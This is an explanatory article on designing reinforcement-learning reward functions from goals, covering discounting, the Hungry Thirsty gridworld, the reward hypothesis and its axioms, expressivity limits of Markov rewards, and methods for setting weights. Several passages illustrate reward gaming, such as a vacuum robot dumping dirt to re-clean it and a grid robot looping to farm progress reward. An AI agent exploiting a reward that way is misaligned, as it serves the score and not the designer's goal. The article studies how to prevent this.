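# Designing reward functions from goals before tuning in reinforcement learning

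## What does a reward function tell a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by acting on its *environment*. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and poker, to run the cooling of data centres and to fine-tune language models. The rewards are the agent's only information about what the designer wants, so someone must write the rule that produces them, called the *reward function*.

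The designer also has to choose the learning algorithm's settings, called *hyperparameters*, such as how large a correction it makes after each experience. In practice, designers mix the two jobs. They train an agent, dislike the result, and change whichever number in the reward or the hyperparameters seems most likely to help. One proposal for separating the jobs is to write the reward from the goal first and tune the hyperparameters afterwards. Whether that is good advice depends partly on what a reward function does by itself, before any algorithm has learned from it.

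### A robot on a small grid

A robot starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid of squares, and its goal is the opposite corner. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, which in this example is just the robot's square. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. An *episode*, or run, is one attempt from start to finish. The goal square is a *terminal state*, because the episode ends there and no more reward follows.

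Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* give a robot of this kind a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run. The shortest route takes four moves, so its return is −4, while a six-move detour has a return of −6. A robot that maximises its return therefore minimises its travel time, even though the rewards don't specify a route.

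Many designers make later rewards count for less. They choose a *discount factor*, written γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step it lies in the future:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of about −3.44 and the detour about −4.69, so the order stays the same. In other problems, changing γ can change which option is better. Knox describes an agent that can circle forever through either of two loops, each two steps long. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Going left forever is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and going right forever is worth 2γ times as much. With the same rewards, the left loop is therefore better when γ is below 0.5, and the right loop is better when γ is above 0.5.

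The discount factor thus helps define what counts as good, and it is easy to misjudge. Self-driving software often acts ten times a second. Knox calculates that at that rate, even a seemingly high γ of 0.99 shrinks a reward to a tenth of its value after about 23 seconds and to a thousandth after about 69. The penalty for a crash a minute away would therefore have little effect on the agent's choices.

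### The goal, the metric, the reward and the hyperparameters

A vacuum-cleaning robot helps to separate four things that people often confuse. The *goal in words* might be "keep the floor clean", which can't yet be used to score a run. The *task metric* is the measure of success that the designer cares about, applied to a whole run. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, consider measuring the amount of dirt the robot cleans up in a shift. A robot can maximise that by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Average cleanliness over the shift is a better metric, but a robot that does a mediocre job all the time can have the same average as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. The designer still has to decide which is preferable, because the goal in words doesn't specify it.

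Often the metric is a stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use a passenger satisfaction score as the metric for minimising passenger discomfort during a car ride. The score can differ from the actual discomfort, and a reward function that matches the score perfectly would have the same error.

The *reward function* is more fine-grained than the metric because it must produce a number after every step. For the vacuum cleaner, Russell and Norvig suggest one point for each clean square at each step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. A *task reward* is a reward function written from the goal alone, whose return ranks runs in the same order as the designer does. The *training reward* is the one the learning algorithm receives. The two can be the same function, but designers often add guidance to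 the training reward.

Hyperparameters are settings of the learning algorithm, such as its learning rate or how often it tries a random action. They affect how fast and how reliably the agent finds a good policy, but not which policies are good. The discount factor is harder to classify. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is formally a parameter of the environment, but that people usually choose it to make learning workable, so it can equally be called a hyperparameter. Knox therefore uses two discount factors. The problem-side one defines the return by which the designer judges policies. The algorithmic one, usually no higher than 0.99 in the deep learning papers he has seen, makes training more stable but moves the algorithm's objective further from the task. Someone who has a single discount factor and tunes it for faster learning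 may be changing the goal without noticing.

### A ranking that exists before training

Given a discount factor, a reward function ranks runs by their return, from highest to lowest. But the same policy can produce both good and bad runs by chance. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) therefore ranks probability distributions over runs by expected return, which is the average return weighted by probability.

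Their example is a car with three possible runs. A safe drive to the destination has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A driving style that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it below safe driving and above staying parked. Knox, using the same numbers, points out that most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one in ten chance of a crash. So a reward function can rank the three outcomes correctly and still misrank gambles between them.

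A ranking of policies also depends on the distribution of starting states. Suppose policy A reaches the goal in two steps from one square and eight from another, while policy B takes four steps from either. If both starting squares are equally likely, A averages five steps and B is better. If nine runs in ten begin on the first square, A averages 2.6 steps and is better. A perfect policy would do at least as well as any other from both squares, so the starting distribution matters most for ranking imperfect policies, which are the ones agents have while they learn and often when they finish.

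In a given environment, the reward function, discount factor and starting distribution determine each policy's expected return, which ranks all the policies. Knox comments on this, "Learning is not a consideration." Changing the algorithm or its hyperparameters leaves the ranking the same and affects only how highly ranked a policy the agent finds. A final policy may therefore be bad because the reward function ranks bad policies highly, or because the algorithm got stuck on a low-ranked policy even though the ranking is sound. Changing the learning rate cannot fix a wrong ranking, and rewriting a sound reward function because the algorithm got stuck risks making the ranking worse.

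Muslimani and colleagues point out that two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. The designer may not care about this difference if the agent trains in a simulator and only the finished policy is deployed. But if the agent learns while deployed, its performance during learning also matters, and so does the ranking of the policies below the best one.

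### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a slightly richer gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, which illustrates these points. Booth and colleagues adapted it to study how people design rewards. In their version, a run lasts 200 steps on a four-by-four or six-by-six grid, with walls that block some moves. Food and water are in different corners, chosen at random and fixed throughout an agent's training. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks.

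The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The state consists of the agent's location, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as many steps of the run as possible not hungry, and the task metric is the number of those steps. The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat.

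The placement of the food and water corners greatly affects how often the agent can eat when it reaches the food. On the small grid, the food and water are between three and nine steps apart. If the agent can become thirsty on each step, one that has just drunk will still be able to eat on arrival about 73% of the time over three steps and about 39% of the time over nine. On the large grid, the longest distance is sixteen steps, and the figure falls to roughly 19%.

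A reward function here is four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], gives one point for every step without hunger, regardless of thirst. Without discounting, its return equals the task metric. With γ = 0.99, a hunger-free step at the end of the run counts for about 14% as much as one at the start, so the match is no longer exact. Booth and colleagues say a reward function "encodes the task" when its best policy matches the best policy under the task reward, which is a looser test than a full match of rankings.

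We can compare two policies without any learning: one that goes back and forth between water and food, and one that stays at the water and drinks whenever thirst returns. The step counts below are invented, but plausible for a layout whose corners are some distance apart.

| The agent is | Task reward | Alternative reward | Steps when commuting | Steps when staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
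| hungry and thirsty (a) | 0 | −1 | 50 | 20 |
| hungry only (b) | 0 | 0.5 | 70 | 180 |
| thirsty only (c) | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| neither (d) | 1 | 1 | 72 | 0 |

Under the task reward, commuting has a return of 80 and staying at the water has a return of 0. Under the alternative, [−1, 0.5, 0.5, 1], commuting has a return of 61 and staying has a return of 70. Staying has the higher return, even though the agent never eats, because half a point for every step of hunger alone adds up over 200 steps. An algorithm that learned to stay at the water would therefore have optimized the alternative reward correctly. Each of the four numbers looks sensible on its own, since the worst condition has the lowest number and the best condition has the highest.

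### Reward what is wanted, not how to get it

The best-known advice on reward design, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, is that the reward signal should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues quote it at the start of their paper. Russell and Norvig give almost the same rule for performance measures, which designers should base on what they want in the environment and not on how they think the agent should behave. They illustrate it with the robot that dumps its dirt. Cleaning is a way of getting a clean floor, but a robot that is rewarded for cleaning can earn more points when the floor is dirty.

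In Knox's grid, this goes wrong quickly even when the designer is right about how the robot should behave. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The return is then the number of moves towards the goal, so a robot four steps away can collect far more than 4 by repeatedly stepping back and approaching again, and it never has a reason to finish. Giving 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other closes this loophole, but it works only until someone moves the goal or the designer turns out to have misjudged which moves lead there. A reward of −1 for every step still works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the designer's beliefs about the route.

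A designer who knows something about how to reach the goal can still use that knowledge. Knox reports that Sutton and Barto would put it in the agent's initial policy or in its initial estimates of the return from each state. The agent can then unlearn a bad hint, which it couldn't do if the hint were part of the reward it is trying to maximise.

In practice, designers depart from this advice, partly for a good reason. A task reward is often *sparse*, meaning that it changes only at rare events such as success. An untrained agent in Hungry Thirsty moves more or less at random. Until it happens to find the water, drink, reach the food before thirst returns and eat, every run under [0, 0, 1, 1] has a return of zero. The reward ranks policies correctly, but all the policies the agent has tried so far are tied for last. Muslimani and colleagues say this is why designers turn to *dense* rewards,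 which vary on most steps and so signal partial progress. Adding reward to guide learning, rather than to state the goal, is called *reward shaping*. Sutton and Barto's own textbook does something similar. Booth and colleagues point out that one of its agents gets a bonus for trying a move, which grows with the time since it last tried that move, purely to make it explore.

A more principled defence of tuning the reward is based on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the agent's goals from the designer's and claim that well-designed internal rewards can improve performance. For instance, an agent that cannot plan far ahead may get closer to what the designer wants if it is rewarded for reaching a nearer goal. If they are right, the best training reward depends on the agent that will learn from it, which is hard to reconcile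 with writing the reward first and never changing it.

People also seem to shape rewards partly out of habit. Knox counts reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, such as rewards for staying close to the centre of the lane. Some of those tasks may have needed shaping. But in Booth and colleagues' study, 97% of participants shaped their rewards for Hungry Thirsty, which didn't need it because every available algorithm could learn from the task reward.

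According to Knox, most reinforcement learning problems in practice have only one reward function, with the shaping already mixed in. Singh and colleagues found that [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] performed best in an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty that had no fixed end. The first two values are the rewards for a hungry agent when it is thirsty and when it is not. The small gap between them encourages the agent to drink, since the goal gives no credit for being hungry without being thirsty. The last two values reward an agent that is not hungry twice as much when it is thirsty as when it is not, which is also not part of the goal. A reader could not tell from the four numbers alone which differences express the goal and which are there to help the agent learn.

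## Which goals can a reward function express?

A designer can derive a reward function from a goal only if some reward function expresses that goal. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that such a function always exists. According to his *reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

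A reward function can trivially express the goal of following one particular policy. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 whenever it doesn't. But a designer who already knew the right action in every state wouldn't need the agent to learn. It is less obvious that a reward function can express a goal when nobody knows the best policy yet, or that it can rank imperfect policies correctly.

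The goals a reward function can express also depend on what information it is allowed to use. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, the action taken and the next state.

### Five conditions on the designer's preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over runs. They prove that a Markov reward function expresses these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

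*Completeness* means that the designer can compare any two options, either preferring one or judging them equally good. This condition fails for someone who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure, an example from *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024). *Transitivity* rules out cycles, such as preferring the fast route to the safe one, the safe one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the fast one.

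*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 2 units of energy a day on average. The fast route earns 10 a day and uses 3 units, the slow route earns 6 and uses 2, and staying in the garage earns and uses nothing. The designer prefers the slow route because the fast one is over the limit. But if the taxi stays in the garage every other day, the fast route averages 5 a day and 1.5 units, and the slow route averages 3 a day and 1 unit. Both are now within the limit, so the designer prefers the fast route.

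*Continuity* means that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. For a self-driving car, there must be some probability of a crash at which driving is as good as staying parked. No such probability exists for a designer who rejects any risk of a crash, however small. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this preference "safety first". Few designers can hold it consistently, because all driving carries some risk and the car would have to stay parked. A designer who refuses a one in ten chance of a crash but would accept a small enough chance meets the condition, and can express this preference with a large enough penalty for crashing.

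The remaining condition is *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose that runs A and B are equally likely and that the designer must add the same extra step, such as a minute of waiting, to the start of one of them. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the condition requires that the designer not care which run gets the step. With discounting, adding the step to both runs may shrink the preference between them by a factor of γ but cannot reverse it, so the early part of a run can't change which continuation is better. This condition fails for a care robot that should give a patient one red pill and one blue pill a day, in either order, because the right pill in the evening depends on which one the robot gave in the morning.

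When the preferences meet all five conditions, a score *u* ranks the runs as the designer does, and it adds up one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *t* is the first step, *h* is the rest of the run and *r*(*t*) is the reward for the first step. The discount factor may differ from step to step, whereas designers usually choose a single γ. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking the same, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore compares rewards to words and preferences to what the words mean.

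If only temporal γ-indifference fails, the designer can still reward each step by how much it changes the score of the run so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, so it isn't Markov.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from tasks instead of axioms in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. The simplest task they define is a list of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. A designer can also rank policies, or rank runs of a fixed length, and either ranking may leave some pairs uncompared. For example, a ranking of runs could put reaching the goal safely within thirty steps first, and reaching a halfway point within twenty steps next. They prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

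For example, suppose the pill robot's state is only the time of day, so it has two states, morning and evening, and two actions, red and blue. The acceptable policies are "red then blue" and "blue then red". If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in the morning and in the evening. Any combination of optimal actions is optimal, so "red then red" is optimal too, and the patient may get a double dose.

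It doesn't help to let one acceptable policy have a slightly higher return than the other. Write *m* for a morning reward and *e* for an evening reward:

$$(m_{red} + \gamma e_{blue}) + (m_{blue} + \gamma e_{red}) = (m_{red} + \gamma e_{red}) + (m_{blue} + \gamma e_{blue})$$

The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. The two sides are always equal, so no reward function can rank the policies this way.

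Another of their counterexamples is less worrying. In it, the designer accepts just one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate these policies, but they produce identical runs, so Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal excludes any preference between them.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how often tasks are inexpressible. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting and checked whether a reward function could express each list. In nearly every setting, some lists could not be expressed, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but they don't measure how many real goals are inexpressible, because designers don't choose their goals at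 random.

The check itself is useful. For a list of acceptable policies, their algorithm works as follows:

- It finds every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. With four states and three actions, each acceptable policy has eight such neighbours.
- For each policy, it calculates how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these visits by the unknown rewards gives the policy's return.
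- It requires all acceptable policies to have the same return and every unacceptable neighbour to have a return lower by at least some margin.
- It solves for the rewards that make this margin as large as possible. If the largest margin is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

The last step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The designer must supply the list of acceptable policies and the exact probabilities with which actions lead to new states, so the method suits small, well-understood problems. Some tasks also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

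### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give up part of the goal. If the designer gives 1 for red in the morning and 1 for blue in the evening, "red then blue" is the only optimal policy, and it is acceptable. However, "blue then red" has a return of 0, less than giving red twice. This would matter if the robot sometimes had no red pills in the morning.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem without this distortion. If the evening state includes which pill was taken in the morning, the designer can give a reward of 1 for choosing the other pill. But the agent then has more states to learn about. Each yes-or-no fact it remembers can double the number of states, so twenty facts can multiply that number by about a million. Memory can also be a running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds such a total to the state,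 which allows goals such as keeping the return within a certain range.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes the *reward machine*, which tracks only the history that the goal depends on. It is a small diagram of stages, each with its own reward function, and certain events move the machine from one stage to another. The pill robot's machine would start at "no pill yet" and move to "red given" or "blue given". In the "red given" stage, only giving the blue pill earns a reward. If the agent can see the machine, it can also use the stages to learn from fewer attempts. But someone has to provide a function that detects the events, which *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) calls a labelling function. And because the machine has a fixed number of stages, it can't keep an unlimited count.

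*Linear temporal logic* replaces the reward with a formula about the whole run, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For a goal such as "never enter the stairwell and eventually reach the charger", the best policy is the one most likely to make the formula true. This is close to how people state goals, but it can be hard to learn from. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a standard guarantee, that the learner will probably find a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience, is possible only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the charger" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still do so.

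A designer can also keep the reward and add a constraint, such as the taxi's energy limit. The best policy may then have to be random. The taxi earns the most by taking the fast route on two days out of three and staying in the garage on the third, which averages 6.67 in earnings and exactly 2 units of energy. No fixed penalty per unit of energy reproduces this policy. The fast route is best every day if the penalty is below 3.33, and the garage is best every day if it is above. At 3.33 the two are tied, so every mixture of them is equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues add that the best policy under a constraint can depend on where the agent starts, which isn't true of ordinary rewards.

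One recommendation for "safety first" preferences is to use two rewards in strict order of priority. The agent compares policies by their probability of staying safe and uses performance only to break ties. At least one deterministic policy is then optimal from every starting state. But the slightest gain in safety outweighs any loss of performance, and good algorithms for such goals are hard to build. If the designer knows the environment well, a single reward may be enough for a given task.

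*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal, pair by pair, by the policy rankings each can express. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. Temporal logic cannot, because every run either passes or fails, so it can't put three policies in strict order when outcomes are deterministic. An objective based on long-run average reward can't distinguish policies that differ only early in a run.

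None of the 17 was both the most expressive and easy to optimize. Their test is strict because it requires a full ranking of policies, not just a good final one. They also left out policies that use memory beyond the current state and did not measure how hard each kind of goal is to learn.

One of the 17 adds a score for how the agent chooses its actions, such as a bonus for variety. Whether this violates the independence axiom depends on which kinds of randomness the axiom covers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices, so such bonuses fit the axioms.

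### Is a single number enough?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2021) argues that many real tasks have several objectives and that agents should receive a separate reward for each. It replies to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who hold that one number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks that involve several objectives or sensitivity to risk.

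A weighted combination cannot express some goals. For example, a delivery robot might serve two hospital wards, with the goal of doing as well as possible for the worse-served one. One plan makes 10 deliveries to the first ward and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third makes 4 to each. The designer prefers the third plan. But with any weights that add up to 1, the third plan scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

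A single number can still express this goal if it isn't a weighted sum. The designer can put both delivery totals into the state and, at the end of each run, give a reward equal to the smaller one. The balanced plan then earns 4 and the others earn 0. This works if the designer wants fairness within each run. If fairness on average were enough, choosing between the lopsided plans by coin toss would be better than the balanced plan, because each ward would get 5 deliveries on average, even though each lopsided plan alone is worse than the balanced one. That preference violates independence, so no single reward function can express it, even with memory.

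Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more flexible. The agent can learn a range of policies in advance and switch between them when priorities change, which an agent that receives only the combined reward can't easily do. This is a good reason to keep objectives separate while their relative importance is undecided. But it doesn't show that a single reward fails once the designer has decided, and having several objectives is not in itself an obstacle to using one.

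### What to check before writing any number

A designer can test a goal against these conditions without training an agent:

- Compare some awkward pairs of outcomes, such as a late but comfortable journey and a punctual but rough one. If you can't say which is better, or that they are equally good, the goal needs more work before it can have a reward.
- For the worst outcome, ask whether any probability of it is low enough to accept. If so, a finite penalty can express the preference. If not, safety needs strict priority over everything else.
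- Decide whether each limit applies to every run or only on average. A penalty can discourage individual runs from going over a limit if the state includes the running total, but a limit on the average may need a separate constraint.
- Think of two runs that reach the same state in different ways. If the best next action differs between them, the state is missing something that the goal depends on.
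- Make sure that the program handing out the reward can detect everything the goal mentions. If nobody records the morning pill, no reward function can tell a correct evening dose from a double one.

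## How is a goal turned into reward numbers?

A goal that passes these checks still has to become numbers. Knox warns that there are no established best practices for this yet, but he sketches a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose the simplest set of *outcome variables*, which are measurements of a whole run, that separates better runs from worse ones. For each variable, find a per-step version that adds up to its value for the whole run.
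2. Combine the variables in a formula with adjustable weights, starting with a weighted sum.
3. Adjust the weights until the formula ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the stakeholder does.
4. Evaluate the result, and go back to an earlier step if something turns out to be wrong.

Later papers often credit this approach to a workshop paper, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* by Knox and MacGlashan (2024). Muslimani and colleagues take their driving example from it, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites it.

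### Choosing what to measure

The robot on the grid needs only one outcome variable, the time it takes to reach the goal. A car needs more, and Shi and Knox describe a way to keep the list short. The designer writes down everything the car should do and asks why each item matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time, so "minimise time" replaces them. Avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes both matter because they reduce cost. "Drive safely" becomes fewer collisions, and "drive smoothly" becomes less discomfort for the passenger.

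Each of these objectives then needs a measurable quantity. Time and cost are easy to measure. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest the peak acceleration or the peak jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. This choice is questionable because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has a high peak without a collision, so it is better to count collisions directly when possible.

They also suggest what to do when measurement is difficult. If nothing measures an objective, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If a measurement isn't available during training, one of its causes may be available instead. If the agent could game one measurement, the designer can use several, chosen so that the agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

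A long list of variables often counts the same thing twice. If the reward includes both jerk and the passenger's rating of the ride, a jerky ride loses points for both. Shi and Knox therefore draw a diagram of which variables cause which. A selection *covers* a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its direct causes. Suppose that trip time and jerk together determine the rating, and that recording trip time costs 1, jerk 2 and the rating 10. Trip time and jerk then cover the rating, so the designer can account for all three at a cost of 3. In larger diagrams, the designer needs the set of variables with the lowest total cost that blocks every path from a root cause to a variable the designer cares about. Standard algorithms find this set quickly.

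However, replacing an outcome with its causes is close to rewarding the agent for how it does the task. If better suspension made passengers indifferent to jerk, a reward based on jerk would still push the car to drive gently, even though the ride would take longer. And even if time and jerk fully determine the rating, a weighted sum of the two may not rank rides in the same order as the rating. Shi and Knox's paper is purely theoretical, so nobody knows yet whether their method produces better lists than an experienced designer would.

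### Making the rewards add up

Trip time is easy to express per step, because each step counts as one unit of time. For goal difference in a football match, the agent can receive 1 when its team scores and −1 when the other team does.

Peak jerk is harder because a maximum isn't a sum. The designer can get around this by counting, at each step, only the increase in the peak. If the highest jerk so far is 3 and the car now reaches 5, this step counts for 2. These amounts add up to the final peak. But the state must then include the highest jerk so far, or the reward won't be Markov.

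The return is easy to interpret when the rewards add up to a single quantity that people understand. With a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the expected return is the negative of the average time to the goal. With 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, it is the probability of winning. If the training log then shows an average return of 0.62 but the agent has won only half its games, the program must have a bug.

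When the return has a plain meaning, it is also easier to notice if nobody would want to maximise it, as with the number of moves towards the goal. Discounting makes the meaning less clear, since with γ = 0.99 a win on the fiftieth step is worth only 0.61. This is one reason Knox advises against discounting in tasks that end.

With several variables, the designer can still keep the return readable by picking a unit. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so the designer can set one weight to any convenient size. If each dollar spent has a weight of −1, the weight on time is the price of a minute, and a passenger can say whether 40 cents a minute is too much.

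Knox's advice is to start with a weighted sum and "stubbornly try to make it work". A weighted sum assumes that each extra minute of travel matters as much as the last, which is wrong for someone who only needs to arrive by nine. But the designer can often fix this by changing the variable to "minutes after nine" and keeping the sum, which is a good reason to follow Knox's advice.

### Setting a weight from a gamble

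In the driving example from the first section, the returns are 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, so a drive with a 10% crash risk ranks above staying parked.

Any negative reward for a crash, whether −1 or −1,000,000, ranks the outcomes correctly. Its size matters only in gambles, where the outcome is uncertain, so the designer needs to consider a gamble to set it.

The useful gamble is the one at the *indifference point*, the crash probability *p* at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If *C* is the return of a crash, then at this point:

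$$(1-p)\times 10 + p \times C = 0$$

With *C* = −50, this gives *p* = 10/60. The reward function therefore ranks driving above staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. The designer can also start from the risk that people would accept and solve for the crash return:

$$C = -10 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Someone who would accept at most one crash in 10,000 drives needs *C* = −10 × 9,999 = −99,990.

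| Highest acceptable crash risk per drive | Return of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | −50 |
| 1 in 100 | −990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −9,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −99,990 |

Few people have an intuitive sense of a one-in-10,000 risk. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, convert the indifference point into kilometres per collision, which they can compare with human drivers' records. If a typical drive is 10 kilometres, a crash return of −50 makes a crash about every 60 kilometres acceptable, while −99,990 requires about 100,000 kilometres between crashes. They use this method to audit published reward functions for driving.

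The right crash return also depends on the returns of the other outcomes. If staying parked leaves someone stranded and has a return of −5, the same limit of one in 10,000 requires a crash return of −149,990. So copying a crash penalty from another project can change how much crash risk is acceptable, even if arriving has the same return in both projects.

Large penalties for rare events make returns hard to estimate. Suppose a car crashes exactly once in 10,000 drives, so its true expected return is 0. A test of 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case the average return will be 10. With one crash, the average will be −90. Both averages are far from the true value, and a learning algorithm that estimates returns from experience has the same difficulty.

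Some algorithms also clip rewards to a fixed range. Knox warns about the effect on a reward function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. Clipping to between −1 and 1 changes the penalty to −1. This raises the collision probability at the indifference point from about one in a million to one in two, even though the designer's code still contains the original penalty.

### Setting several weights from comparisons

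With more variables, the designer needs more answers from the stakeholder. Suppose a passenger would pay $10 to save 30 minutes but wouldn't pay $20. Saving a minute is then worth between 33 and 67 cents to them, and asking whether they would pay $15 halves that range. Ten questions that each halve the range narrow it by a factor of about a thousand.

Shi and Knox extend this method to any number of weights. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and an algorithm picks the next question so that either answer will rule out a large share of the remaining space. The number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of variables, and higher precision requires few extra questions. The questions are "would you rather" choices between invented runs, so the algorithm can construct the exact comparison required and round the numbers to make them easier to read.

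The algorithm skips any question that earlier answers have already settled, so the answers can't contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also prevents the method from detecting mistakes. If the passenger misreads one question, their answer may rule out their true weights, and no later answer will reveal the problem. Repeating some of the questions at the end would be a quick way to check for such mistakes.

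Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, automate more of the procedure. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and they agree on a few variables and write code to measure them. The method then invents runs by drawing a random total for each variable. Each question is which of two runs is better, and the method chooses the pairs whose ranking varies most among the sets of weights that fit the earlier answers. The two runs differ in at most two variables, to make them easier to compare.

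Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two objectives for each. In one experiment, a language model received a written description of the objective. It either wrote a reward function directly or answered the comparisons from which the method learned the weights. The researchers scored each reward function by how closely its ranking of 500 runs matched the true reward function's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

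For the insulin objective that focused on health risks, the reward functions written directly scored 0.27 on average, and those learned from comparisons scored 0.85. A much more detailed description, based on the code of the true reward function, didn't help the direct method. It scored 0.21 with that description and 0.16 with no description, and these differences are well within the noise of three repetitions. So even with a good description of the goal, the model wrote poor reward numbers directly, but it usually picked the better of two outcomes. Learning from comparisons also did better in most of the other settings, though it did worse on one of the traffic objectives.

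No people answered questions in these experiments. In another experiment, a simulated stakeholder answered 1,000 comparisons when it made no errors, or 2,000 when its answers included some randomness. A person taking ten seconds per comparison would need almost three hours to answer 1,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can sensibly compare invented runs that may be physically impossible. They measured how well the reward functions ranked runs, not how well agents trained with those functions behaved.

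### Tiers instead of exchange rates

*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for designers who can't say how much risk a better chance of success is worth. It divides states into goals, obstacles and a background of all other states, and each run ends when the agent reaches a goal or an obstacle.

One policy *dominates* another if, at every moment, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some moment it is strictly better on one of the two. For example, a policy that reaches the goal sooner with the same risk at every moment dominates the slower one. If it reaches the goal sooner but is also more likely to hit an obstacle, neither policy dominates, and the method treats the designer as indifferent between them. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it.

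A reward function that gives one number to each group is a *tiered reward* if it satisfies this rule:

$$r_{obstacle} < \frac{r_{background}}{1-\gamma} < r_{goal}$$

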